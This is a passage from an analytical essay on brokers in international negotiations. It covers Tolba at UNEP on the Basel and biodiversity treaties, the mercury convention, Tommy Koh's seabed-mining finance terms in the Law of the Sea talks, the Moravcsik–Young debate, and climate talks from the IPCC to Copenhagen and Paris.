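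Nobody doubted that the waste was poisonous, so scientists had little left to prove. Tolba recalled that he first heard of the problem from journalists. Switzerland and Hungary had proposed treaty talks, and UNEP's Governing Council approved them in June 1987, before the scandals peaked. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was also about to launch its own convention, and Johnson describes UNEP's first draft as in effect a carbon copy of the OECD's. Environment & Society Portal's *Waste Governance* therefore goes too far when it credits Greenpeace and the Organization of African Unity (OAU) with forcing governments to draft a treaty almost single-handedly. But the campaigners and the African governments did change what the talks were about. Most of the waste that crossed borders went from one industrialised country to another, as the lawyer Katharina Kummer Peiry points out in *Basel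 Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, yet the public argument was almost entirely about rich countries dumping on poor ones.

African states wanted a complete ban on moving hazardous waste across borders. In May 1988 OAU ministers called the dumping of waste in Africa "a crime against Africa and the African people". Industrialised countries wanted to keep a controlled trade, especially in waste that firms could recycle at a profit.

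UNEP supported controlling the waste trade through a procedure called prior informed consent. The exporting government must tell the importing country, and every country on the route, what the shipment contains, and the shipment may leave only after all of them have agreed in writing. A country that wants no foreign waste can ban imports, and the other parties must then forbid exports to it. For a government that can inspect cargoes and trust its own officials, this is nearly as good as a general ban. The African objection was that some governments could not do this. Morifing Kone, Mali's environment minister, warned that developing countries had too little technical capacity to stop unscrupulous individuals from dumping waste illegally.

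UNEP argued that a complete ban would also stop shipments to countries that could treat the waste more safely than the country that had produced it. The position was reasonable, but it put UNEP on the exporters' side of the main question. According to Kummer Peiry, developing countries and environmental groups saw it as a betrayal. Tolba had leaned towards the Americans in the ozone talks too, and it did him little harm, but hardly any developing countries had taken part then. This time many took part, and the agreement needed their consent.

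A conference in Dakar in January 1989 ended in open disagreement, and the next negotiating session failed to produce a new draft. Tolba called informal talks at short notice in early March, which restarted the drafting. He then had a mild heart attack and an operation, but soon returned to work.

When the final conference opened in Basel on 20 March, Kone and other African ministers proposed about two dozen amendments. Tolba had some warning, because in February African ministers had used the OAU's *Resolution on Global Convention for the Control of Trans-boundary Movement* to call for a common position on fixing the draft. He asked the Swiss chairman, Flavio Cotti, to adjourn before any other minister could speak, and took the African representatives and the other dissatisfied delegations into a side room. By his own account, they sat there from 10:30 a.m. until 10 or 11 p.m., and he let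 nobody leave. They agreed that the text already covered most of the African points and settled the five or six that remained.

The 116 states adopted the convention unanimously on 22 March. Thirty-five of them and the European Economic Community signed it immediately, according to *Ending the traffic in toxic waste*. But a statement on behalf of Mali's president, who chaired the OAU, said the African states would not sign yet because the treaty was too weak. West Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States also held back, for the opposite reason. In July, in the OAU's *CM/Res.1225 (L)*, African ministers still found "inadequacies" in the text. A broker can get ministers to agree on a text, but their governments decide afterwards whether to join.

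Governments would probably have agreed on a treaty without Tolba. The OECD was ready to negotiate one, and its members produced most of the waste, so the exporters might have written a similar system of notices and consent themselves. Tolba's contribution was to keep the African states in the negotiation long enough to adopt a text with the exporters. A UNEP working group had already recommended a consent requirement in 1985.

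Greenpeace suggested the clause that mattered most to the African states in the long run, which would have the parties reconsider a ban at regular intervals. African governments meanwhile agreed on a regional import ban, the Bamako Convention. By early 1994 more than 100 countries had banned imports in their own laws, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. That year the parties decided to prohibit exports from OECD to non-OECD countries, and in 1995 they turned the decision into an amendment. It came into force only in December 2019, thirty years after Basel.

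### Biodiversity: a treaty that its first sponsor refused

The biodiversity talks began partly with an American proposal for an umbrella convention that would tidy up the existing wildlife treaties. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which had been drafting its own treaty, wanted governments to protect species where they live. Wolfgang Burhenne, who chaired IUCN's law commission, attended UNEP's Governing Council in 1987 as an observer and feared that the umbrella plan would end this work. He and the British representative, Martin Holdgate, worked out a compromise that wrote support for IUCN's draft into the council's decision.

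Developing countries then shifted the talks towards biotechnology, because most of the genetic material that firms use for new crops and medicines comes from their territory. They wanted a treaty that recognised their sovereignty over this material, and they refused to accept one that left biotechnology out. This approach gave many poor countries a reason to want a treaty. But the United States, a large exporter of biotechnology, worried about its patents and about rules for trade in genetically modified organisms, and it became one of the loudest opponents. The new idea thus divided the parties, whereas in the ozone talks the evidence of damage had given every government some reason to want controls.

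Tolba prepared the first formal draft of the treaty, which governments considered in February 1991, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Governments wanted the treaty ready for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. With less than nine months to go, Tolba told the delegates that a tight timetable could not justify compromises that sacrificed content, according to UNEP's record.

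The last session took place in Nairobi from 11 to 22 May 1992. Delegates had trouble contacting their capitals, which Johnson counts as one of Tolba's opportunities. McConnell describes Tolba's "bullying, cajoling, wheedling and threatening tactics". Tolba accused Japan of taking up space and saying nothing, and told Mexico to decide whether it wanted to join the OECD or stay with the developing countries. He was always polite to the Americans because he did not want to give them an excuse to walk out.

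Money was the hardest issue. The donors wanted to pay through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and UNEP had set up. Developing countries objected that the World Bank dominated it. At three in the morning Sweden suggested leaving the GEF out of the convention, and one developing country after another thought it could accept that. For McConnell and several other donor delegates, this would have ended the negotiations.

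Tolba told the meeting that the GEF was the only mechanism the major donors would trust with their money. He said that if delegates wanted a treaty without the countries that would pay more than three-quarters of the cost, they could write it somewhere else. He stood up to leave, but India's head of delegation stopped him with a last proposal to keep the GEF out of the article on finance and name it in a separate article as an interim arrangement. Tolba closed the meeting at once so that everyone would think it over.

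The final text followed the Indian proposal. The donors got the fund they trusted, and the developing countries did not have to accept it as permanent until it changed how it was run. The fund later made those changes, and the parties kept it. India proposed the compromise only after Tolba had made the talks seem close to failure. His threat also worked against the countries most eager for a treaty, because the donors could more easily do without one.

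Governments adopted the convention on 22 May. France refused to initial the Final Act because the text contained no global lists of species and habitats to protect. The American delegate signed the Final Act but called the convention seriously flawed, above all on intellectual property, finance, technology transfer and biotechnology, and blamed a "hasty and disjointed approach". At Rio, George H. W. Bush's administration refused to sign the convention. Bill Clinton's administration signed it in 1993, but the Senate did not approve ratification.

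More time might have produced a tidier text, but the legal scholar Laurence Boisson de Chazournes, whom Johnson quotes, argues that the deadline protected the treaty from critics who hoped to drag out the talks until the subject disappeared. Nor would delay have removed the main American objections, which concerned what developing countries saw as the point of the treaty. In the ozone talks in London in 1990, the reluctant countries wanted money, which richer countries could provide. In Nairobi the reluctant country was the richest one, and it wanted the others to give up clauses they cared about. Tolba had nothing to offer that would have persuaded it. He probably made the difference between a treaty in time for Rio and a later one, though most governments wanted some agreement and might well have reached it without him.

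### Why governments took the climate talks elsewhere

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and they had good reason to expect to run the treaty talks too. In November 1990 Margaret Thatcher told a climate conference in Geneva that governments should work mainly through the two organisations. On 21 December the UN General Assembly instead put the negotiations under its own authority and gave UNEP and the WMO a supporting role. The resulting convention mentions UNEP once, in a formal reference to the Global Environment Facility.

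Johnson reports a suggestion, which he calls mainly speculation and does not attribute to anyone, that Tolba had brought this on himself by being too successful and too "pharaonic". On this account, Tolba had forced governments into concessions, for example on ozone, that they might come to regret. With even more at stake in the climate talks, they may have felt safer with somebody else in charge.

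More evidence supports the other explanation. In *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, Boisson de Chazournes writes that developing countries rejected a negotiating committee under UNEP and the WMO because they felt that the scientific panel had not properly addressed their concerns about poverty and development. Tolba had pushed other governments harder over CFCs. The European Community had been among his main targets in 1987, yet Thatcher, who led one of its largest members, was now recommending UNEP.

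The timing also suggests that the 1990 decision was not a sudden reaction to Tolba. Malta, whose proposal became the basis of that decision, had already brought climate change to the General Assembly in 1988. In December 1989 the Assembly decided to prepare the Rio summit through its own committee and a new secretariat, although UNEP's Governing Council had offered to prepare it. The formal reason was that the summit would deal with development as well as the environment. Johnson is not entirely convinced, because the Assembly took most of the agenda almost word for word from UNEP's draft, but the choice fits what developing countries wanted from the climate talks a year later. Governments also left the biodiversity negotiations with Tolba, which suggests that they did not simply want to be rid of him, though they may have trusted him with wildlife and not with energy.

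Less than two years earlier, developing countries had accused UNEP of betraying them over hazardous waste. A more plausible version of the charge is that some of them may have remembered this when they chose a forum for climate. Neither Johnson nor Boisson de Chazournes makes this connection, so it is a guess.

Tolba also ceded some influence himself. He was unenthusiastic about a second major environment conference, and Lars-Göran Engfeldt, a Swedish foreign ministry official, suspected that he feared for UNEP's central role. According to the political scientist Maria Ivanova's history of UNEP, reviewed in *Review Essay 58* (Franczak, 2021), Tolba stayed on the sidelines before and during the Rio summit, and his staff could not challenge him. Other scholars have blamed UNEP's decline on its voluntary funding, its low rank within the UN and its location in Nairobi. These may explain why UNEP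 found it hard to recover, but it had the same handicaps when it succeeded in 1987.

On this evidence, the dispute between rich and poor countries is enough to explain the General Assembly's decision, and Tolba's manner was at most a minor cause. Either way, he could not contest the decision. He had staff, expertise and a better record than anyone else in the field, but he could act as a broker only where governments let him.

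### Mercury: the same evidence before and after an election

Mercury damages the nervous system. In the 1950s and 1960s it poisoned thousands of people around Minamata, Japan, who had eaten fish contaminated by a chemical factory. UNEP published a global mercury assessment in 2002, and Norway and Switzerland proposed a binding treaty the following year (Eriksen and Perrez, *The Minamata Convention*, 2014). The United States resisted until Barack Obama's administration reversed the policy, according to Legal Planet's *A new treaty on global mercury* (2013). In February 2009, the month after Obama took office, UNEP's Governing Council agreed that voluntary action had not been enough and set up a committee to negotiate a treaty by 2013.

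Andresen, Rosendal and Skjærseth of Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute analysed this change in terms close to Young's in *Why negotiate a legally binding mercury convention?* (2013). They credit UNEP's secretariat with intellectual leadership because it supplied new information about how serious and widespread the problem was. They find that many supporters of a treaty, especially UNEP and the European Union, provided "instrumental leadership", which corresponds roughly to Young's entrepreneurial kind. They credit the United States with power-based leadership through unilateral action. Once it had changed sides after its change of government, other opponents, including large emerging economies, found it politically harder to keep refusing.

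The assessment, the proposal and UNEP's secretariat were all in place in 2008 but had not produced a mandate. The change just before the decision was a new administration in Washington. Knowledge had put the issue on the agenda and given Obama's officials a basis for acting, but for six years it had not overcome American opposition.

What the United States did may still not count as leadership in Young's sense. Its shift mattered mainly because it stopped blocking a treaty, which left the remaining opponents isolated. The label fits if American officials changed sides in order to bring the others along, but not if they did so because a new president had different views on pollution and the others then reconsidered on their own.

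Others may also deserve credit for the mercury initiative. *From Arctic Science to International Law* traces it mainly to research on mercury's effects in the Arctic, and says a working group of the Arctic Council, a forum of the northern states, played an important part. This fits with UNEP's role, since a secretariat needs findings before it can spread them. China's position is harder to explain. In *Mercury pollution in China*, Rosendal, Andresen and colleagues describe how the Chinese authorities went from seeing no significant problem to adopting a policy based on research. China might therefore have softened even without the American reversal, though probably more slowly. The reversal better explains the timing of the mandate, while China's own research better explains its willingness to control mercury at home.

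No single broker dominated the mercury negotiations as Tolba had dominated earlier ones. At the last session, in Geneva in January 2013, delegates from 137 governments worked from a text by their chairman, Fernando Lugris of Uruguay, and finished within a week, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 January 2013* (2013). Governments adopted the treaty in Japan that October and named it after Minamata, and the United States joined in November.

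## The Law of the Sea: a brokered treaty that the United States rejected

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers nearly everything that states do at sea, from fishing and navigation to mining the ocean floor. More than 150 states negotiated it between 1973 and 1982. They argued longest about the deep seabed, and the United States voted against the whole treaty because of the seabed rules. Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador to the United Nations, brokered much of the agreement on those rules. He chaired the talks on mining finance and became president of the conference in 1981. Unlike Tolba, who worked from an international secretariat, Koh was one of many national delegates.

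### Pardo's proposal

Manganese nodules are lumps of ore scattered over the deep ocean floor that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. A British expedition found them in the 1870s, but nobody could mine them then. In 1965 John Mero published a book with estimates so large that many readers expected commercial mining to begin soon. Two years later Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, asked the UN General Assembly to treat the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. Under his proposal, no state could claim it, and the income would go mainly to poor countries. *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining* (Berman, Owley and Broad, 2026) quotes Pardo as saying that human activity in the deep "could mark the beginning of the end for man", but could also lay the foundations of a prosperous future for everyone.

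The idea of a common heritage predates Pardo, whom Koh later called the father of the conference. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) traces it to the nineteenth-century jurist Andrés Bello, who wrote of a "common patrimony" of nations. Prince Waithayakon of Thailand used the phrase "common heritage of mankind" when he presided over the first UN conference on the law of the sea in 1958. In December 1965 a committee at a White House conference recommended that a UN agency hand out the mining rights. Somebody else would therefore probably have raised the nodules at the UN within a few years. Pardo's contribution was to put the idea to newly independent states when they were looking for a fairer share of the world's wealth. The Assembly set up a committee on the seabed in 1967, and in 1970 it endorsed the principle without a dissenting vote.

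Governments could all vote for the principle because it left open who would mine. Most developing countries took it to mean that an international body should mine on everyone's behalf. Most industrialised countries thought that companies could mine under licence in return for payment. Lowe, in *The International Seabed and the Single Negotiating Text*, adds that countries with mines on land feared the competition. As late as July 1979 the conference's president, Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, said that the most serious problem was still to give the common heritage some form and substance, according to United Nations records (1980).

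### One package and no votes

The delegates treated the law of the sea as one package, so a state had to accept all of it or none. Coastal states wanted control of the resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, where fishermen caught 99 per cent of the world's fish. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, and developing countries wanted a share of the seabed. A government could therefore give way on one subject in return for a gain on another, which it could not have done in separate talks. But a quarrel over seabed nodules could also hold up the rules on fishing and shipping.

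The conference's rules allowed voting, but a "gentleman's agreement" attached to them committed delegates to seek consensus first. In *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, Koh (1983) writes that delegates never voted on a matter of substance until the last day, because the interests at stake were too serious. The developing countries had enough votes to pass any mining code they liked, but they could not make American, German or Japanese companies invest under it.

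After six weeks of deadlock in 1975, delegations asked the chairmen of the three main committees to draft a text (Lake, *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*). This gave the chairmen a good deal of power, since a delegation that disliked a clause now had to find support for changing it. Three years later the delegates limited that power by barring any president or chairman from altering the text on his own initiative unless the full conference showed "widespread and substantial support" for the change (United Nations, 1978). They also set up seven negotiating groups for the hardest subjects. Each began with the countries most concerned, but any other could join. Koh led the second group, on finance, and so had to broker under stricter rules than Tolba later did in Geneva.

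### How much should a miner pay?

By then the delegates had agreed in outline on a "parallel system", in which private and state companies would mine alongside the Enterprise, a mining company owned by the new International Seabed Authority. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had helped bring this about in 1976 by offering to help finance the Enterprise if companies were guaranteed access to the seabed. His offer is the clearest case of structural leadership in these talks, because he used American money and technology to move the developing countries towards a compromise.

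The Authority would also need income, and nobody had mined the deep seabed before. Mati Pal, the UN economist who was secretary of Koh's group, explained the choices in *Financial Arrangements*, a talk published in 1979. A company would pay a fee when it applied and an annual fee until it began production. After that it could choose between two systems. Under the single system it would pay a percentage of the value of its metal, whether or not it made a profit. Under the mixed system it would pay a smaller percentage and a share of its profits. The single system was included for the socialist countries, whose state enterprises did not calculate profits in the Western sense. Western governments preferred the mixed system because the Authority would share the risk.

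The limit on the payments depended on how profitable a mine would be. The companies had estimates, but the developing countries had no reason to trust them. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of a deep-sea mine for an American research programme, not for the conference. The user entered assumptions about ships, processing plants, running costs, metal prices and taxes, and the model calculated the mine's yearly cash flows and its internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which the present value of the money coming in equals that of the money going out. A delegate could change one fee and see how it affected the return.

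The negotiation scholars Roger Fisher and William Ury made this a textbook case. In their account, India proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site and the United States wanted none. India's delegate learned from the model that a fee due five years before the first revenue would make mining nearly impossible. The Americans, who had relied mostly on figures from the companies, learned that a mine could bear some initial fee. Both changed their positions. An early fee is such a burden because a company that wants to earn 15 per cent a year has to get back about $121 million for every $60 million it pays five years earlier.

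Sebenius (1982) explains in *The computer as mediator* that such a model can help because negotiators can say the evidence "convinced" them, and so move from an entrenched position without "conceding" to an opponent. But the model has to look independent, which the companies' own figures never could.

The talks were less tidy than the textbook version. Koh's April 1979 report to the conference, *Segundo informe del Presidente del grupo de negociación 2* (United Nations, 1979), records that the developing countries, which negotiated as the Group of 77, were still asking for a payment of $60 million. They now wanted half of it one month after the contract was signed and the other half when production began. Thailand's delegate asked the industrialised countries whether they accepted the estimated rates of return in Koh's proposal, and what rates they would want instead. They replied that the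 figures were correct but rested on assumptions that might never come true, and declined to propose their own.

So the two sides could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about what return was fair. Pal had expected this. The right rate differed from company to company, and MIT's model showed that a firm could raise its return by borrowing more. According to Pal, Koh thought that delegates should stop arguing about "pseudo-objective solutions" and look for a political one. The model could show that a proposal would make mining unviable, but not how to divide the profits of a viable mine.

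### Koh's formula

Koh linked two disputes that the delegates had been handling separately, one over financing the Enterprise and the other over charges on private companies. The Group of 77 thought that the Enterprise would start with too much debt, because Koh's earlier draft financed its first mine with one part cash to two parts borrowing. In April 1979 he changed this to equal parts, with member states providing the cash as long-term, interest-free loans. He reasoned that developing countries would be more willing to lower the early charges on private companies if they were confident that the Enterprise would have its money. In the same United Nations report he cut those charges slightly. Under the mixed system, the first production charge fell from 3 to 2 per cent, which reduced the Authority's total income by only $17 million.

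A hypothetical mine shows how Koh's terms worked. In a normal year it sells metal for $300 million, spends $144 million on running costs and deducts $50 million for construction costs. Under the single system, the company owes 8 per cent of its sales, or $24 million. Under the mixed system, it pays 2 per cent, or $6 million, and has $100 million of profit left. Most of this profit comes from transport and refining, and countries such as Canada refused to let the Authority tax refineries on their soil. Koh therefore attributed 35 per cent of the profit to the mining itself, and the Authority took 45 per cent of that, or $15.75 million. The total is $21.75 million, a little less than under the single system. If falling prices cut sales to $200 million, the company still owes $16 million under the single system, although it has only $6 million left after its costs. Under the mixed system, it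 owes about $4.3 million.

The industrialised countries still objected. They wanted to attribute only about 20 per cent of the profit to mining, and they disliked a flat rate that took little account of how profitable a mine was. The Soviet Union had wanted a ceiling of 7.5 per cent on the single charge and no annual fee. It got neither, but said it would accept Koh's package as a final compromise. The table compares the April terms with those in the 1982 treaty. Where a cell gives two figures or ranges, the second applies after ten years of production under the single system, or once the company has taken in roughly twice its development costs under the mixed system.

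| Payment | Koh's text, April 1979 | Treaty, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Annual fee before production | $1 million | $1 million |
| Single system: charge on the metal's value | 8%, then 13.5% | 5%, then 12% |
| Mixed system: charge on the metal's value | 2%, then 5% | 2%, then 4% |
| Mixed system: profit attributed to mining | 35% | mining's share of development costs, but at least 25% |
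| Mixed system: Authority's share of that profit | 45%, then 65% | 35–50%, then 40–70% |

The last two rows contain most of the compromise. The industrialised countries got the method they had asked for, which attributed profit to mining according to its share of the costs, and the developing countries got a guarantee that at least 25 per cent of the profit would be attributed to mining. The Authority's share now rose with profitability. In the early years it was 35 per cent of the profit up to a 10 per cent return on the mining investment, 42.5 per cent of the profit between a 10 and a 20 per cent return, and 50 per cent of anything above that. Companies that expected low profits could expect to pay the low rates, and developing countries that expected high profits could expect the high rates, so both could sign without agreeing on whose forecast was right.

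Pal doubted that the payments would raise enough money to reduce world poverty much, or even to fund the Enterprise, and he warned that higher taxes might "kill the goose". The delegates were also arguing partly about who owned the seabed, which a better tax rate could not settle.

### The American rejection

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and his administration announced a full review of the draft treaty just before the spring session. Mann Borgese reports in *The Draft Convention on the Law of the Sea* that the announcement paralysed the conference politically, although technical work went on. Koh had just become president of the conference after Amerasinghe's death, and the conference could not get an answer on the draft from the United States, its most important member.

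The Americans came back in 1982 with a long list of amendments. They objected to limits on production and to a clause that could force companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise. They also wanted more influence in the Authority, and feared that other states could later amend the mining rules without the Senate's consent. Several smaller Western states drafted compromises, but these did not satisfy the Americans.

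Koh and his colleagues made one large concession. Under a resolution that accompanied the treaty, companies that had already spent money on exploration could register as "pioneer investors". They would get exclusive rights to explore their sites and an automatic right to a mining contract later, provided that a country sponsoring them signed the treaty. Koh argued that this settled the question of access. He also thought the production limit would have no practical effect, since so few firms were likely to mine in the next twenty years. He considered the remaining American objections mostly ideological.

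He was probably right about the production limit, but this did not help him. A broker can find a better number when the parties disagree about money, but the new administration objected to the kind of institution the others were creating, and the Group of 77 would not abandon it. On 30 April 1982 the United States, which had always insisted on consensus, called for a vote. The conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Britain and West Germany abstained, and neither signed. *Conflict Resolution* (Broadus and Hoagland, 1984) describes how governments and companies then manoeuvred for mine sites inside and outside the treaty.

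### The 1994 agreement and mining without the treaty

The treaty needed 60 ratifications, and for years nearly all of them came from developing countries. In 1990 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal consultations on the mining rules, which Satya Nandan of Fiji, then the UN official in charge of the law of the sea, had initiated. Nandan later chaired the group that negotiated the new agreement, this time as Fiji's delegate. The group worked from an unsigned draft of August 1993 that delegates called the "Boat Paper". Six pioneer investors, including China, India and Russia, proposed amendments to it.

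Nandan and colleagues attribute the change of mood to the political and economic upheavals since 1982. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and many developing countries had turned towards markets. Nobody was mining the nodules commercially, so less was at stake. A deadline also helped, because the sixtieth ratification, in November 1993, meant that the treaty would enter into force a year later with its original mining rules and without most of the countries that could pay for the Authority.

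The General Assembly adopted the new agreement on 28 July 1994. It removed the compulsory transfer of technology and the subsidies for the Enterprise, and it let each main group of states protect its interests in the Authority's council. It also cancelled the detailed payment terms that Koh had worked out, leaving the Authority to write new ones. In November 2023, Roth, Kirchain and Moore (2023) of MIT returned to the Authority with *Financial Payment System for Deep Sea Mining of Polymetallic Nodules*, which compares ways to charge miners.

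The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, and Germany, Britain and most other industrialised countries joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. American governments have generally treated the rules on navigation and coastal zones as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the treaty. On mining, they have kept to an older claim that one group of countries cannot cancel another country's rights by writing a treaty that country has not joined. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* defends this claim. Supporters of the convention reply that the common heritage principle has become general law.

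On 24 April 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. Five days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held exploration contracts from the Authority, applied for an American permit to mine in the Pacific. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state could authorise this alone. In January 2026 NOAA, the American ocean agency, changed its rules to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. Although the 1994 agreement had met most of the objections of 1982, the United States had kept its 1980 law as an alternative to the treaty.

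### Does anyone need a broker?

Moravcsik names four brokers as the usual examples of successful entrepreneurial leadership: Koh, Tolba, and two leading figures in European integration, Jean Monnet and Jacques Delors. He argues in *A New Statecraft?* that scholars pick a negotiation that succeeded, find an energetic person in it and conclude that the person caused the success, without asking whether governments could have done the same work. He questions why governments, which have millions of trained employees and long experience of bargaining, should need ideas or information from a handful of international officials.

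Moravcsik tested this on five episodes in European integration: the Treaty of Rome (1950s), the common agricultural policy (1960s), the European Monetary System (1970s), the Single European Act (1980s) and the Maastricht Treaty (1990s). Officials of the European institutions had no vote or money of their own in these negotiations, so any influence had to come from proposing ideas, mediating or mobilising support at home. He found that they made a distinctive difference only to the Single European Act, and that this difference was secondary. In the other episodes, their efforts were usually late, redundant or futile.

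Young replied that this missed the purpose of brokers. He argued that governments get stuck even when they have all the information they need, because they make threats and promises and commit themselves publicly to positions. In a rejoinder, *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* (1999), Moravcsik quotes Young's phrase for this, "rigidities arising from the use of threats, promises, committal tactics". He answers that a party with a reason to hide its true position from its opponents will also hide it from a mediator. Moravcsik adds that talks usually stall because governments cannot get a deal past voters, firms and ministries at home. Arms talks between East and West, for example, dragged on for years and then moved fast once Mikhail Gorbachev had changed what the Soviet Union wanted.

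The finance talks support Young more than Moravcsik. Knowledge was scarce, since no mine existed and many delegations had no experts on the subject. Moravcsik accepts that bargaining may be harder among many states, and his evidence comes from a few rich European governments that met constantly. The industrialised countries' refusal to name an acceptable return is also the kind of tactic Young described. Koh could work without knowing their secret limit by publishing a figure that no delegation had to present as its own, listening to both sides complain and adjusting it.

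But other people could have done some of this work. Norway supported Koh's figures and offered its own plan for financing the Enterprise. Koh was an ambassador, not an international official, and Moravcsik's theory predicts that disinterested governments will supply mediators. Koh's case is therefore weak evidence on whether states need international secretariats, though it suggests that they sometimes need a broker.

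The events of 1981 and 1982 fit Moravcsik's account much better. The American position changed because of an election, and Koh, for all his skill, could not change it back. The settlement of 1994 also followed a change in what governments wanted, although they still needed four years of consultations to reach it. Without Koh, the conference would probably have adopted a treaty anyway, because many states were already claiming 200-mile zones and the naval powers wanted agreed limits. The finance terms would have come later or been cruder, and the Reagan administration would almost certainly still have voted against the treaty.

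## Climate change: from the first scientific panel to the Paris Agreement

Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. In between, they came to agree on most of the science but kept arguing over who should act on it. Researchers went to eight of the yearly climate conferences and asked attendees whom they saw as leaders. The other cases lack this kind of evidence.

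### Bert Bolin and the panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in November 1988 under its first chairman, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who served until 1997. Stockholm University's *Bert Bolin* credits him with making the panel a model for international environmental assessments. The panel does no research of its own. Scientists write its reports, but governments commission them, nominate authors and comment on drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until nobody objects.

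This procedure lets governments weaken the text, but it also makes the text hard for them to disown. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval* (2022), writes that it turns member states into "active participants in the assessment process" and gives them a sense of ownership. In 1995, for example, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait contested how strongly the summary should attribute climate change to human activity. The delegates eventually accepted that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". The wording was cautious, but a government that had approved it could hardly tell the treaty negotiators that the cause was unknown.

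Bolin was lucky in his timing. According to an IPCC anniversary brochure (IPCC, 2020), climate change was not yet much of a political issue, so governments mostly sent people with scientific or technical training. They also left the panel's elected officers considerable freedom to organise the work. The officers had only a year and a half before the first report was due in 1990. They used it to hold workshops and conferences, because the report would have little influence unless the best scientists took part and their colleagues accepted the result.

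In its 1990 report, the panel said it was certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. It calculated that holding carbon dioxide at that year's level would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 per cent. The UN General Assembly opened its own treaty talks that December. The 1992 convention followed the panel in framing the problem, and its objective is to stabilise concentrations at a safe level. But developed countries accepted only a voluntary aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, far short of the cut the panel had calculated.

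Bolin has a good claim to intellectual leadership, though a narrower one than Molina and Rowland's in the ozone case. Other scientists had discovered the problem, and UNEP and the WMO already had a small advisory group on greenhouse gases. Governments would therefore have received some report without him, but they would have found it easier to ignore one they had not approved.

### Why the science did not settle who should cut

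The panel could not decide how countries should divide the emissions cuts between them. In a hypothetical example, country A has 100 million people and country B has 500 million. Each emits 1,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but A industrialised earlier and has emitted three times as much as B over its history. Scientists show that the two countries together must cut their annual emissions by 40 per cent, or 800 million tonnes, and both governments accept this finding.

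| Rule for sharing the cut | A cuts (million tonnes) | B cuts (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 400 | 400 |
| In proportion to past emissions | 600 | 200 |
| Equal emissions per person afterwards | 800 | 0 |

All three rules protect the climate equally well, and each can be reasonably defended. The United States and China were in a similar position. By 2015 China produced about 29 per cent of the world's emissions and the United States 14 per cent, but the United States had emitted more than any other country over time and its emissions per person were still high. For *Preferred principles for distributing climate mitigation efforts*, Hjerpe, Löfgren and colleagues asked 170 delegates and more than 300 observers at the 2009 Copenhagen conference how strongly they supported each of eight principles for sharing the effort.

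The convention glossed over the dispute with the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" and listed the developed countries in an annex. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for those countries alone. That July, the US Senate had already voted unanimously against any treaty that did not also commit developing countries in the same period. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, leaving the European Union (EU) in what a former Swedish chief negotiator, writing for Oxford Climate Policy, calls a leading position.

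The dispute may have faded since. *In search of common ground* (2026) analyzes countries' speeches at 13 conferences and finds that their emphasis has shifted from differentiated responsibilities to the urgency of acting together. But ministers can leave a dispute out of their speeches while their negotiators continue it.

### Denmark's conference and France's

Governments had meant to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at the Copenhagen conference in December 2009. Denmark, as host, held the presidency. The official negotiating texts were long and full of disputed passages, so the Danes wrote a shorter one and showed it to a few governments. *The Guardian* published it on the second day of the conference. Many developing countries concluded that the host was secretly preparing a deal without them, and they then distrusted any text from the presidency.

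Halfway through the second week, Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen took over as chair from Connie Hedegaard, who knew the negotiations much better. On the last night he gathered fewer than thirty countries to draft a political statement. The group was reasonably representative, with members from the island states, the poorest countries and Africa, but the full conference had given it no mandate. Barack Obama then reached the decisive bargain with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, in a meeting that included neither the Danes nor the rest of the EU.

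Obama announced the Copenhagen Accord on television before most delegations had seen it. Rasmussen presented it to them at about three in the morning and gave them an hour to read it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and others objected, partly to its content and partly to how it had been reached. Because adoption required consensus, the conference only "took note" of the accord.

Denmark could not have produced a binding treaty even with better chairing, because China and India would have blocked binding targets for themselves and Obama had no climate law from Congress to back his offer. But Mexico's presidency the following year suggests that a better chairman might have got the accord adopted. In Cancún, Foreign Minister Patricia Espinosa consulted openly, and the conference accepted most of the same content, including the voluntary pledges and the promise of $100 billion a year for developing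 countries by 2020. Only Bolivia objected, and Espinosa overruled it. She does not deserve all the credit, since governments had had a year to get used to the terms.

France had six years to study Denmark's mistakes before it held the presidency in 2015. According to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, the French brought staff from several ministries into one team. The Danish climate ministry and prime minister's office had pursued conflicting aims. Foreign Minister Laurent Fabius invited heads of government only for the first day, so that nobody would wait for them to improvise a treaty at the end.

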